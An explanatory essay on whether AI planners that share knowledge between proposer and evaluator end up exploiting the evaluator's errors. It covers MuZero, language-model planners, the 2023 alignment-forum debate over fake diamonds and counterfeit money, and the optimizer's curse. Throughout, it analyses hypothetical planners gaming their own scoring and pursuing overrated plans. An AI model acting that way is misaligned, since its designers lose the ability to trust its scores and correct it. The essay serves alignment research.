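# Can a planner exploit errors in its own judgement that it cannot represent?

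## A planner that proposes and judges with the same knowledge

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that generates candidate plans, scores them and acts on one that scores highly. Go programs work this way, as do some robot controllers and some agents built on language models. Many planners learn from data, and some use the same learned knowledge to generate plans and to score them. That knowledge will contain mistakes. Does the planner then end up with plans that look good only because of a mistake, or is it unable to exploit a mistake that no part of it can detect?

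Take a robot arm whose task is to stack one cube on another. It works from a camera image of the table as it is now and a second image of the table as it should look at the end. In the designs that Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, examined, a neural network called the encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, the latent state. A second network, the predictor, takes a latent state and some actions and outputs the latent state that should follow. To plan, the software draws a batch of action sequences at random, runs each one through the predictor, and computes a cost:

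cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

Here ẑ_T is the latent state the predictor gives for the end of the sequence, and z_g is the latent state of the goal image. The software uses the cross-entropy method: it keeps the sequences with the lowest cost, draws the next batch close to them, and repeats. The arm then carries out all 25 steps of the chosen sequence before the software takes a new image and plans again.

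The same parts appear in other planners. The *proposer* generates candidate plans, which in the stacking robot are drawn at random. The *world model* is the learned component that predicts what a plan would lead to. The *evaluator* scores the plan, in the robot's case by its distance from the goal. The *representation* is the set of internal features in which the system encodes situations. The planner cannot distinguish two situations with identical features, even if they look different on the table.

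### How the parts come to share their knowledge

The stacking robot's proposer is close to random and is guided only by the scores. Other designs learn the proposer too. *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner in which a second network, trained on recorded robot movements, suggests whole action sequences based on the output of a fixed encoder. These suggestions compete with random draws, a world model refines the pool, and the best candidates guide the next round. If the encoder drops some detail of the scene, neither the proposer nor any evaluator that reads the same features can use it.

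AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, uses a single network that outputs both a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. The search tries the moves that the first output favours and scores the resulting positions with the second. Earlier versions used two separate networks, which the designers chose to merge. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared the two arrangements and found that merging the networks made move prediction slightly worse but position estimates better. It also added around 600 points of playing strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. They attributed the gain partly to faster computation, but mainly to "a common representation that supports multiple use cases".

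AlphaGo Zero has the rules of Go built in, so its predictions of what a move does to the board are exact. Its successor MuZero learns that part as well. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

- s⁰ = h(observations) turns what the program has observed into a hidden state.
- (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and gives the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
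- (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ) gives move probabilities and a value estimate.

The probabilities p steer the search and the value v scores what the search finds. Both come from the same hidden state, and training adjusts all three functions together.

A designer can get the same arrangement from a language model by writing several prompts. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP (Reasoning via Planning), in which one prompt makes the model suggest next steps and another makes the same model describe the state that each step would produce. For some tasks, a further prompt makes the model judge whether the step is correct, and the probability of the word "Yes" counts towards the step's score. Another of RAP's scores is the probability with which the model generated the step, so whatever made the model likely to suggest a step also raises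 its score. RAP worked well for its time, averaging 64% success on block-stacking puzzles of two to six steps, where ordinary step-by-step prompting failed almost completely. Later systems extend the idea to other settings. WebDreamer, an agent described in the survey *World Models* (2026), uses a language model to simulate the web page behind each possible click. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model writes out, in plain sentences, the next state and reward for each candidate move in a game.

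People often use the same knowledge to propose plans and to judge them. A driver crossing town, for example, thinks of routes and estimates their times from the same memory of the streets. If the driver doesn't know that a road is closed, neither step will account for the closure.

A proposer and an evaluator that share the same knowledge can still differ. Two outputs of one network use the same features but weigh them separately, so one output may respond to a feature that the other nearly ignores. A language model has the same weights under every prompt, but two prompts can produce conflicting answers.

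### An error by whose standard?

An *evaluator error* is the gap between the score a plan gets and its true value by the designers' standard. If S(p) is the score of plan p and V(p) its true value, the error is

E(p) = S(p) − V(p)

and a positive E means that the evaluator overrates the plan.

Hara and Suzuki count a stacking trial as a success when the cube is within 4 cm of its goal position and the robot's hand is within 2 cm of its own. The planner doesn't contain this rule and judges plans only by latent distance. If that distance is close to zero for a plan that leaves the hand 3 cm from its goal, the plan gets an excellent score even though the trial would count as a failure. Nothing in the planner registers the error, and more computation on the same scores won't reveal it.

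This makes "exploit" a slightly awkward word. The designers would see a planner that settles on such plans as gaming its evaluator, even though it is doing well by its own judgement.

A person can sometimes check a judgement against the outcome. A traveller who books a hotel because of doctored photographs will object on arrival, because they wanted a good room. Some planners can do something roughly similar. A Go program in training uses the result of each finished game to correct later value estimates, but it doesn't yet have the current game's result while it is searching for a move.

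### Two ways to lack a representation of an error

The claim that a planner "cannot represent" an evaluator error can mean two quite different things.

Suppose a host is choosing between a pesto and a tomato sauce, and one guest has a nut allergy. If the host doesn't know about the allergy, the two menus look equally good, and comparing them further won't help. This is an *omission error*, in which a feature that matters is missing from everything the planner represents. If the host knows about the allergy but believes that a few ground nuts do no harm, the host can tell the menus apart but gives the difference too little weight. This is a *weighting error*, in which the feature is represented but scored wrongly. Even the second host represents only the nuts and not the *error*, because nothing marks the pesto as a misjudgement.

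Suppose the planner gives plan p the score S(p) = s(φ(p)), where φ(p) stands for the features of the plan and its predicted outcome. An omission error arises when two plans have the same features, φ(p) = φ(q), but different true values. Both plans then get the same score, so at least one score is wrong, and no change to s can correct both. The representation φ has to change. With a weighting error, plans that deserve different scores have different features, so a better s would be enough.

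A latent state can also omit information by encoding it too imprecisely. Hara and Suzuki tested how well a linear regression could recover the position of the robot's hand from the latent state. On the stacking task, which had a tolerance of 2 cm, the median error was 3.2 cm for a model trained from scratch and between 2.1 and 4.0 cm for three pretrained encoders. Good and failing plans can therefore be indistinguishable to the planner, although a linear regression can miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly. When the researchers made the hand's position an extra training target, the readout error of the model trained from scratch fell to 0.14 cm. Training on the positions of both hand and cube raised the success rate from 30% to about 35%. This suggests that imprecision caused some of the failures, but most trials still failed, and each figure rests on a single training run.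 With one pretrained video encoder, V-JEPA 2, a better readout accompanied a lower success rate. The planner ranks plans by distance, and including a feature in the representation doesn't determine how much it affects that distance.

MuZero's hidden state only has to support good predictions of rewards, values and moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require it to match the true state of the game, or even to hold enough information to reconstruct what the program observed. This saves a great deal of effort, but a detail that never mattered to those predictions in training may be missing from the hidden state.

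A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, may call a red traffic light green because it has no internal trace of the red, or because it has the trace and fails to use it. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened. To tell the two apart, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect evidence for the right answer in a model's internal states. They applied it to wrong answers about colour, material and shape, and estimate that the evidence was present in 84% of these errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A more cautious calculation, which allows for mistakes by the probe under an assumption about how it behaves on highlighted and obscured images, gives at least 77.5% and 61%.

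A probe shows only that an outsider could extract the information, not that the model could have used it. So Veikherman and colleagues also increased the model's attention to the object in question, which corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern across three models and twelve benchmarks: the middle layers already contain the evidence for the right answer, but it has little effect on the output until the last few layers. These models were answering questions, not making plans, and the two that Veikherman and colleagues probed are small. Still, the results are a good reason not to conclude from a bad score that the relevant feature was missing.

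### Targeting and selection

A planner could come to keep choosing plans that its evaluator overrates in two ways, and a sorting toy that the philosopher Sober discussed in *The Nature of Selection* shows the difference. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, someone pours marbles through a filter with round holes. The round marbles all happen to be red, and none of the square ones are. Only red marbles come out at the bottom, but the filter sorts by shape and cannot detect colour. *From Toys to Games*, an essay on natural selection as a filter, uses the toy to explain how a trait can spread merely because it is linked to another trait that helps survival.

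A child who picks out the red marbles by hand ends up with the same pile as the filter. You can tell the two apart by adding a round green marble, which the filter lets through and the child leaves behind.

A planner is *targeting* evaluator errors, like the child, if it proposes plans because they carry an error. It is *selecting* for them, like the filter, if it ends up with plans that carry an error more often than chance, though no part of it marks the error as one. The counterpart of the green marble here is a sound plan with exactly the same score as an overrated one. A planner that merely selects on score is indifferent between the two plans, while one that targets errors prefers the overrated plan.

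The toy understates the problem in one respect, because a marble's colour doesn't help it through the hole, whereas an overestimate is part of a plan's score and can itself make the plan rank first.

A learned proposer makes the two harder to tell apart from behaviour alone. MuZero's training adjusts its move probabilities to match the moves its search favoured. If the search favours an overrated move, the network will give that move a higher probability next time. This is still selection by the definitions above, because a high score has merely fed back into the proposals, but an observer might well describe it as targeting the evaluator's weak spots.

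### Two answers, and what could decide between them

Writers on AI alignment forums debated in 2022 and 2023 whether a planner can exploit a *shared blind spot*, a class of errors that its proposer and evaluator both fail to notice. Some argued that it cannot, because exploiting these errors would require a distinction that neither part can draw. Others argued that search can pick out errors that no part of the planner represents, and that the evaluator then approves the result, so nothing checks these failures.

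Both can be right, about different errors. The host who has never heard of the guest's allergy cannot choose nuts because of it, but may serve them anyway. A planner can target a weighting error, though. If it overrates a feature it represents, it can choose plans with more of that feature because they score higher. Showing that a planner cannot target one kind of error therefore doesn't show that its plans are free of that error, and it shows nothing about the other kind.

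Experiments can test parts of this question separately. When a planner searches a learned model, researchers can carry out the chosen plan and compare the outcome with the model's prediction. If the gap widens as the planner searches harder, that suggests selection but provides little evidence about targeting. With game programs, researchers can check the evaluator against the actual winner. An opponent built to beat such a program can reveal errors that the program's own search fails to correct, but because the opponent is a separate searcher, its success doesn't show that the program would seek out the same errors by itself.

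The key measure when language models check their own answers is *false acceptance*, the evaluator's approval of a wrong answer or a bad plan. Comparing a model's verdicts on its own work with a different model's verdicts can show how far the blind spots are shared. The most direct test is to optimise a language model against its own judgement while measuring quality independently. If the model's own score rises while the independent measure falls, then shared knowledge did not prevent exploitation in that case, whether or not anything in the model represented the error.

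## The argument that shared knowledge prevents exploitation, and the replies

The longest version of this dispute took place on an AI alignment forum in February 2023. A system is *adversarially robust* if it keeps working when someone searches for inputs that break it. A public chatbot needs this property because some of its users try hard to make it misbehave. The person who opened the discussion couldn't see why a powerful AI system would need it to be safe when nobody is attacking the system.

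One participant replied that the attacker is the planner's own search. They argued that any learned evaluator will probably give very high scores to some bad plans, and that a search for high scores is therefore also looking for those plans. A second participant disagreed, arguing that a planner that has learned to value something has no particular reason to hunt for cases in which it would misjudge that thing. The second participant became the main defender of the no-exploitation argument, and the first became its main opponent. They argued mostly through two examples, fake diamonds and fake money.

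### Diamonds and Liemonds

Suppose designers want a planner that makes diamonds. Training goes well, except that the evaluator also gives full marks to "Liemonds", the opponent's name for fakes that cost far less to make. The planner expects a much higher score from research into Liemonds than from research into diamonds, so it chooses Liemonds and fills the world with fakes.

Suppose the planner's budget pays for either 10 diamonds or 100 Liemonds, which are fake diamonds, and the evaluator awards one point for each stone. The diamond plan scores 10 and is worth 10 to the designers, so its evaluator error is zero. The Liemond plan scores 100 and is worth nothing, so its error is 100. To prefer the Liemond plan, the planner only has to predict that one process yields 10 objects it counts as diamonds and the other yields 100. It doesn't need to represent the difference between a real stone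 and a fake one.

The defender accepted that this planner would take a Liemond if it came across one, but doubted that it would ever plan to make one. Diamonds and Liemonds come from different processes, so someone trying to make diamonds may well produce bad diamonds, but won't produce a Liemond by accident. A planner with the goal "get diamonds" will read about how diamonds form, or ask a jeweller for some, and nearly everything it learns will be about real diamonds. To learn how to make Liemonds, it would have to ask different questions, and its training has given it no reason to ask them.

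The opponent compared the fakes to needles in a haystack. If there are 1,000 ways to make Liemonds among all the plans that the planner could consider, a good search will find one. Training might steer the planner away from all but five of them, but a good search would still look for those five. The defender answered that the number isn't fixed, because what the planner considers depends on what it has learned, and each success with real diamonds makes it more likely to look in similar places next time.

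The defender has a good point about where a search begins, but the argument depends on fakes being hard to reach from there, and fake diamonds are not. Anyone who reads about diamonds for an afternoon will come across cubic zirconia, and a planner looking for a cheaper way to make "diamonds" would have good reason to keep reading.

### One design that both sides agreed about

The opponent also described a planner that draws a whole future history h, including its own action, with probability

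P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T)

Here U(h) is the evaluator's score for the history, T is a small positive number, and the sum runs over every possible history h′. A smaller T makes the planner more likely to draw the histories with the highest scores. If the diamond history scores 10, the Liemond history scores 100 and T is 10, the planner is e⁹, or about 8,000, times as likely to draw the Liemond history.

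The defender agreed that this planner would need a robust evaluator, but thought that considering every possible history was a bad way to plan. It takes far too much computation, and the planner must then protect itself against the worst of what it has considered. A sensible planner would draw a few candidates from a generator that has learned from past successes and take the best of them. Those candidates will resemble plans that worked before, which the evaluator judges most accurately. The defender was willing to bet that this would hold even for the top few of 10,000 generated face images.

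The opponent replied first that, for some kinds of world model, an efficient algorithm gives exactly the same result as weighing up every history, so the amount of computation alone doesn't rule the design out. The second reply was that choosing from a batch is safe only if the generator rarely produces a candidate that the evaluator overrates. A batch of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing such a candidate if they occur once in a million, but it will contain about ten if they occur once in a thousand, and those ten may well rank highest. The defender's argument therefore has to give some reason to expect that the planner's proposer rarely suggests plans that its evaluator overrates.

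### Counterfeit money and the four premises

The second example shows the defender's reasons most clearly. In it, a planner whose task is to get a million dollars might end up with a high score and no money in two ways. It could tamper with its own memory or senses so that it later believes it is rich. The opponent didn't expect this, because the planner would predict a future in which it has no money, and its present evaluator would give that future a low score. The planner could also print counterfeit notes. If the evaluator rates these as highly as real ones, it will give the predicted future a high score.

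The defender's case against the counterfeiting plan has three premises, and a fourth comes from the idea that a planner can think about its own planning:

1. To construct a plan for counterfeiting, the world model must represent counterfeiting.
2. The evaluator reads the same predicted state as the rest of the planner, so it sees that feature too.
3. The proposer learned from plans that earned real money. Nothing in training rewarded steps towards counterfeiting, so the proposer has no learned pull towards them.
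4. A planner that can reflect on its own thinking avoids ways of planning that would fool it.

The first two premises form the shared-feature argument. Exploitation seems to require a proposer that is sensitive to something its evaluator can't detect. The defender thought this was a strange assumption to make about a planner whose parts all read the same state. If both parts work from the same features, the evaluator can use any feature available to the proposer to lower the plan's score. The other two premises are about the planner's inclinations, and are meant to explain why it wouldn't try to exploit a flaw even if it could.

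### A planner can construct a plan that it has never met

The opponent thought the premise about the world model left too little room for invention. Nikola Tesla had no three-phase motor in his picture of the world before he invented one, but he knew enough about electricity and magnetism to work it out. Similarly, a planner that can think of opening a print shop can probably think of printing money, even if its training included no counterfeit notes.

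This is a good reply to the claim that a planner can only repeat what it has met before. It is weaker against the shared-feature argument, because a planner that has worked out how to counterfeit money represents the steps by then, and the evaluator can read them.

A more serious weakness in the premise is that representing the steps of a plan is different from representing what is wrong with it. A planner might represent the paper, the ink, the press and the resulting stack of notes, but have no feature that distinguishes legal money from forgeries. This omission error wouldn't stop the planner from constructing the plan.

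### Seeing a feature is not scoring it correctly

Even if the planner represents the difference between real and counterfeit notes, and that feature reaches the evaluator, the evaluator may not give counterfeit notes a low score. The opponent argued that an evaluator only has to output a big number or a small one, so whether it in some sense has information about counterfeiting hardly matters if the number is big.

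For weighting errors, the shared-feature argument guarantees only that the evaluator could mark the plan down. Whether it does depends on what training taught it about the shared feature. A planner that never saw counterfeit notes in training may have learned to respond to any pile of banknotes, including counterfeit ones. The vision-language models in the previous section had a similar problem, since they often gave a wrong answer even when they contained evidence for the right one.

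The defender expected the evaluator to catch up, because a capable planner would have to go on learning after deployment, and the evaluator would learn new facts about money along with everything else. That could work where the world supplies a correction, as when a bank refuses the notes, but it is less reassuring where the only sign of a mistake is that the designers would object if they knew. The opponent also warned that if people stop labelling outcomes and the designers go on training only the proposer, the proposer will get better at satisfying an evaluator that nobody is correcting.

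### What a proposer learns from its evaluator

The third premise, that the proposer has no learned pull towards the flaw, depends on how the designers train it. In *policy-gradient* training, the software makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. In *actor-critic* training, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and a second, the critic, learns to estimate how good a situation or an action is. The software adjusts the actor according to the critic's estimates. The actor corresponds to the proposer and the critic to the evaluator. The opponent expected actor-critic training to dominate because the actor learns much more from each example. But some of what the actor learns is the critic's mistakes.

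Suppose the critic slightly overrates blue diamonds. Training then reinforces actions that lead to blue diamonds more than it should, and the actor comes to favour blue. Later, the planner encounters a bucket of blue paint in a new place. If it's clever enough, it may start painting diamonds. No part of the planner had to discover the bias by examining the critic, because training had already copied the bias into the actor.

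The defender replied that the critic's output shapes the actor but isn't the actor's goal. The actor responds to whatever features preceded good feedback in training, rather than estimating how the critic would rate each plan and choosing the one with the highest estimate. No training episode involved counterfeit money, so the actor received no feedback about it.

Each account seems right about its own example. The critic's bias toward blue could influence what the actor learned because blue diamonds appeared in training, whereas counterfeit notes never appeared and so could have no such influence.

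An actor can therefore absorb an error only if training included some feature the error can attach to, though that feature need not be the flaw itself. For example, an actor that learned to like cheap production methods because they yielded more diamonds is drawn towards Liemonds, even though it has no representation of fakes.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that the risk of exploitation also depends on where the training signal comes from. The essay considers AI systems that rely on a second model, the helper, for oversight or feedback. It argues that the main system is more likely to exploit the helper if it is trained to optimise the helper's output, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of that output, as when the helper only inspects the system from outside. By this reasoning, a close training link between proposer and evaluator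 adds to the danger, although the essay offers no measurements to support this.

The opponent also worried that training would correct individual flaws in the critic without penalizing the actor's habit of trying odd tricks. In the opponent's example, the actor stumbles on a flaw in the critic about every 100 training steps and gets a high score from it. People label the outcome as bad, and over the next 50 steps the critic learns to score it properly. The actor's habit then stops earning rewards for a while but is never penalized, and 50 steps later it earns a reward again. The defender thought the habit would fade anyway, because ordinary diamond-making earns rewards all the time and would gradually crowd it out. The numbers were only illustrative, and neither side had measurements.

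The proposer is an imperfect copy of what the evaluator favours, and the evaluator is an imperfect copy of what the designers want. Some bad plans will score highly but never occur to the proposer. The opponent saw no reason why the plans the proposer misses should be exactly the ones the evaluator overrates, so that the two sets of errors cancel out. The defender had part of a reason, since both learned from the same experience and the proposer tends to stay close to it. But this makes the errors match only roughly, and the match gets worse as the planner moves into situations that training didn't cover.

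### Planners that distrust their own judgement

The fourth premise comes from three 2022 posts by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner. The last, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (Turner, 2022), compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about getting a high rating from his mother. If he becomes clever enough, he will look for anything that produces the rating, including ways to fool her. The other child cares about working hard, so he would gain nothing by fooling anyone.

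Turner concedes that a planner whose whole aim is to find the plan with the highest rating will exploit the rater, and thinks it hopeless to build a rater that could withstand this. But Turner claims that capable agents needn't work that way. For Turner, a value is an influence on decisions. Someone who likes candy has thousands of small learned tendencies, such as reaching for candy when it's in view or planning to get some when hungry. These tendencies steer the person's thinking, but the person doesn't search for whatever would trigger them most strongly.

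A reflective agent also uses the same values to decide what to think about next. Suppose an agent that values diamonds could spend the next hour either improving how it synthesizes them or simulating a hostile superintelligence that would talk it into a worthless plan. It predicts that the second option would lead to few diamonds, so it chooses the first. Turner also gives a human example, a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself, he'll stay away from the house.

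The example also shows that a planner can avoid a flaw in its judgement only if it represents something that warns of the flaw. A man who didn't know what the house did to him would accept the next invitation. The warning can be general. A person who knows that they are easily persuaded can refuse to hire someone to write the most convincing plan possible, even if they don't know which false claim would have convinced them. Such caution could protect a planner from some errors that it cannot identify, but only if the route to them looks suspicious. It would not help if the route looked ordinary, such as researching a cheaper way to make gemstones.

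One critic of Turner's posts made the related objection that the agent itself decides what counts as adversarial. Something the designers consider a trick may look to the agent like a clever new idea. In the Liemond example, the planner refuses to simulate hostile superintelligences, as Turner predicts, but it still makes Liemonds because they are acceptable by its own standard.

Turner answers a similar complaint by pointing out that if a parent likes lattes and their child likes mochas, the child isn't searching for ways in which their tastes differ. This is a good argument against targeting, but the child will still order a mocha and disappoint the parent who is paying for a latte.

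Turner's post includes a preliminary program for a reflective planner, with a warning that it leaves a lot out. The program starts with an empty plan, draws five possible changes from a generator, and predicts what each would lead to. It adopts a change if the part of the agent that values diamonds responds more strongly to the predicted result than to the current plan, and continues until it finds no more improvements. If that part counts Liemonds as diamonds, the program will switch to Liemonds whenever the generator suggests it and the predicted total goes up. Any protection against this would have to come from the generator or from the world model's predictions about the planning itself.

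A commenter on Turner's post doubted that capable agents would stay as Turner describes them. In the commenter's example, the hard-working child moves to a tropical island during a pandemic, with no teachers, no classmates and a grandmother who keeps baking cakes. Little there triggers his old habits, but he can still notice that he values hard work, make it an explicit goal, and plan around the distractions. However, an agent can maximise an explicit goal, and any mistake in how it has stated the goal then matters a great deal. Another commenter replied that the child's learned habits must have led him to adopt the goal, so they still direct his behaviour. Even if they do, he may have stated the goal inaccurately.

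### Getting the right values in

Turner's comparison assumes two children whose values are already formed. Another critic asked how the mother was supposed to produce the second one. She might easily end up with a child who values *difficulty* and signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

The same can happen with diamonds. A trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced them. Or the agent might be thinking about "pretty, transparent rocks" when it earns a reward for making real diamonds, and come to value such rocks instead. It would then pursue pictures or clear quartz with all its ability. Reflection wouldn't help, because a reflective agent protects the values it has. The critic concluded that Turner had moved the problem from the evaluator to the values, and that anyone comparing the two designs has to count the errors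 in both.

Turner replies that values don't have to be perfect. If you removed one of the thousands of tendencies that make up someone's liking for candy, they would still like candy. This seems right for small gaps, and it usefully corrects the idea that any imperfection leads to disaster. But an agent that values quartz is missing more than a small piece of a liking for diamonds.

A defender of Turner's view then argued that such an agent has no special motive to do what humans would rate badly, because it is just as happy with a plan that scores well by both its own values and human ones. The critic replaced "values" with "evaluations" in that defence and claimed that it worked equally well for the child who only wants a high rating.

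Indifference between plans with equal scores offers no protection when the overrated plan has the higher score, as the Liemond plan does.

### Human planners as evidence

Turner admits to having no satisfactory program for a reflective planner but points out that "effective reflective agents do exist". People evaluate their own plans with imperfect judgement, and most of them get by without looking for the thought that would fool them most thoroughly. This is decent evidence that a planner can function without a robust evaluator. The human record is less encouraging about whether the planner's plans would be free of the evaluator's errors.

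People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*. An obstacle that the person hasn't thought of is missing from both the plan and the estimate, like the driver's closed road. People often remember earlier delays but give them too little weight. So the fallacy can involve both omission and weighting errors, and both can occur without anyone searching for them.

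Underestimation isn't clear evidence of selection, however. If people underestimated the length of every project by the same proportion, they would still rank the projects correctly. To show selection, researchers would have to find that the plans people choose are more overrated than the plans they reject.

People also tend to examine an argument less critically when it is their own than when they believe someone else made it. They have the knowledge to find a flaw in both cases, but are less likely to use it on their own argument. This is evidence against assuming that a planner will apply everything it knows when it checks its own proposals. A planner might catch more of its errors if it judged its plans as though another planner had made them.

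The opponent in the 2023 exchange also gave a human example. Someone who cares about saving lives might decide to help people freeze their heads, so that a computer can one day run their minds in a pleasant simulation. Human concern for others arose among people with bodies and genes, and from the standpoint of evolution this plan is a bizarre misfire. The person sees no error in the plan, which applies their concern for others to a situation that played no part in shaping that concern.

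Human planners consider only a handful of plans, and other people often object to the bad ones. Their success is therefore weak evidence about the systems that worry the opponent, which consider millions of plans without anyone else checking them.

### Where the premises fail

With an omission error, the planner can construct a bad plan without representing what makes it bad, so the first premise fails. The second is true but gives no protection, because the evaluator has all the proposer's information and neither represents the flaw. The proposer has not learned to favour the flaw itself, but it can favour something that accompanies the flaw, such as a low price. Reflection helps only if some more general warning sign leads the planner to reject the plan. The argument establishes that a planner cannot target an omission error, but it leaves open whether the planner will select for one.

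With a weighting error, the planner represents the relevant feature and the evaluator detects it. The argument fails because it assumes, without stating it, that the evaluator will then score the feature correctly. The premise about the proposer also fails if the evaluator's mistake affected the proposer's training, as with the blue diamonds, and the planner can then seek out the overrated feature directly. Reflection is most likely to work here, because the planner has the information it needs to question its own score. But it also needs a reason to think the score is wrong, and a planner that has no objection to counterfeit money lacks that reason.

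## What search selects when nothing represents the error

A planner cannot deliberately search for a flaw that no part of it represents. Its plans may still end up with the flaw, depending on how the flaw relates to the score and how many plans the planner compares. Decision analysts have studied the simplest case, in which the errors are random noise.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company asks analysts to estimate the value of several projects. The estimates are noisy but *unbiased*, meaning that if the analysts estimated the same project many times, the results would average out to its true value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if the company always funds the project with the highest estimate, the projects it funds will on average be worth less than estimated. This is because a project usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because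 the analysts happened to overrate it.

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Let v be a project's true value and v̂ its estimate. Call the project with the highest estimate w, and the project that is truly best t. Then

v̂_w − v_w ≥ v̂_t − v_t

because w has at least as high an estimate as t, and t has at least as high a true value as w. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimates are unbiased. The left-hand side is the company's disappointment, so it averages zero or more.

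If all n projects have the same true value, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected disappointment is σ·mₙ, where

mₙ = ∫ x · n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(x) dx

is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Here f is the density of that distribution and F is the probability of a draw below x. The value of mₙ is 0.56 for two projects, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and about 3.24 for 1,000.

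The curse is weaker when the projects' true values differ, because noise then changes the winner less often. With three projects whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the company picks the best one 73% of the time and its expected disappointment is 0.54σ. The original paper gave 0.22σ for this example, but Smith and Winkler (2007) reported a mistake in their simulation and published a corrected figure.

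The curse is also weaker when the estimates share their errors. Suppose two projects are equally good, and each estimate is either too high or too low by the same amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the company will choose an overestimated project. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. Similarly, when a planner scores every plan with one world model, only mistakes that favour some plans over others can affect its choice, because a mistake that raises all the scores equally doesn't change their order.

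The effect can be large in practice. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) analysed 5,610 transport project decisions, each with 1 to 33 alternatives. The chosen projects cost $2.77 billion more than planned in total. They attribute only about 24% of this overrun to a general habit of estimating too low, and the rest to selection. Nobody knows what the rejected alternatives would have cost, so the split depends on a statistical model. If the split is roughly right, most of the overrun came from choosing the lowest estimates, without anyone having to look for errors in them.

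### Correcting a high score, and where the correction fails

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about a project's value instead of taking it at face value. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the score S equals the true value plus a normal error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the expected true value V of a project with score S is

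E[V | S] = μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (S − μ)

If τ and σ are equal, this moves every score halfway to the average. If the assumed distributions are right, a planner that ranks plans by the corrected scores will choose plans that are, on average, as good as those scores predict.

When every estimate is equally noisy, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner chooses the same plan but expects less from it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is excessive optimism about the chosen plan, not a bad decision.

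If some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can change the decision. A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box gives the number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls, and shows how many sides the dice had. One label reads 50 and its dice had one side, so the box contains exactly 50 coins. The other nine boxes contain 45 coins each, but their dice had 20 sides, and the highest of their labels reads 60. A player who chooses the box labelled 60 therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50.

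The correction needs a distribution of true values and a measure of how noisy each score is. Ben-Haim asks where these would come from. One answer is to estimate them from many past results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a method that does this for experiments and can pull some estimates towards the average more strongly than others.

This helps only as far as past results resemble the plans under consideration. *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* quotes a warning that a search over a very wide range of possibilities will find any large flaws in the assumed distributions. If a planner wrongly believes that its scores for one type of plan are accurate, the overrated plans of that type will keep their high scores after the correction.

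### The best of 1,000 plans

In a hypothetical example, a planner generates 1,000 plans at random and picks the one with the highest score. Let *a* be the part of a plan's value that the evaluator scores correctly, *b* the contribution of a feature that no part of the planner represents, and *e* a mistake in scoring a feature that the planner does represent. Initially, all three are independent standard normal variables.

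**An omission unrelated to the score.** The score is a and the true value is a + b, where b is unrelated to a. The winning plan's score and true value both average 3.24. A high score gives no information about b, so b averages zero among winners, as it does among all plans.

Some winning plans will still be bad. About 0.13% of them, or roughly one in 740, have a b below −3, the same share as among all plans. If such a b means that someone gets hurt, a planner that makes 10,000 choices will hurt about 13 people. A harder search would not change this number. The planner also misses opportunities, because an evaluator that could also score b would choose plans worth 4.58 on average.

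With a **weighting error**, the score is a + e and the true value is a. The winning score now averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58. Half of that is error, so the chosen plan is worth about 2.29 on average. The planner overestimates the plan's value, but the plan is still far better than a random choice, which would be worth zero on average.

Both e and b average zero, but only e inflates the winning score. A planner chooses plans by score, so the inflation depends on the average worth of plans with a given score. With the weighting error e, plans that score 3 are worth only 1.5 on average, even though plans worth 3 do score 3 on average. With the unrelated omission b, plans that score 3 are worth 3 on average.

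**An omission tied to the score.** The score is a and the true value is a + b, as before, but now b is −1.5a plus standard normal noise. The winner still scores 3.24. Its expected b is −1.5 × 3.24 = −4.86, so its expected true value is about −1.62, which is worse than the expected value of 0 from choosing at random.

In this version, b is below −3 in about 5% of all plans but about 95% of winning plans. The planner doesn't represent b, but it still selects for harm because harm is correlated with what it optimizes for. A homeowner who knows nothing about builders' workmanship and always hires the cheapest one will tend to get bad workmanship for the same reason.

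More search makes the result worse. The highest-scoring of ten plans has an expected true value of −0.77, and the highest-scoring of a million about −2.43, because each point of *a* comes with a loss of more than one point of *b*. If the loss were only half a point, more search would still find better plans, though the score would exaggerate the improvement. If the loss were exactly one point, more search would not change the expected true value.

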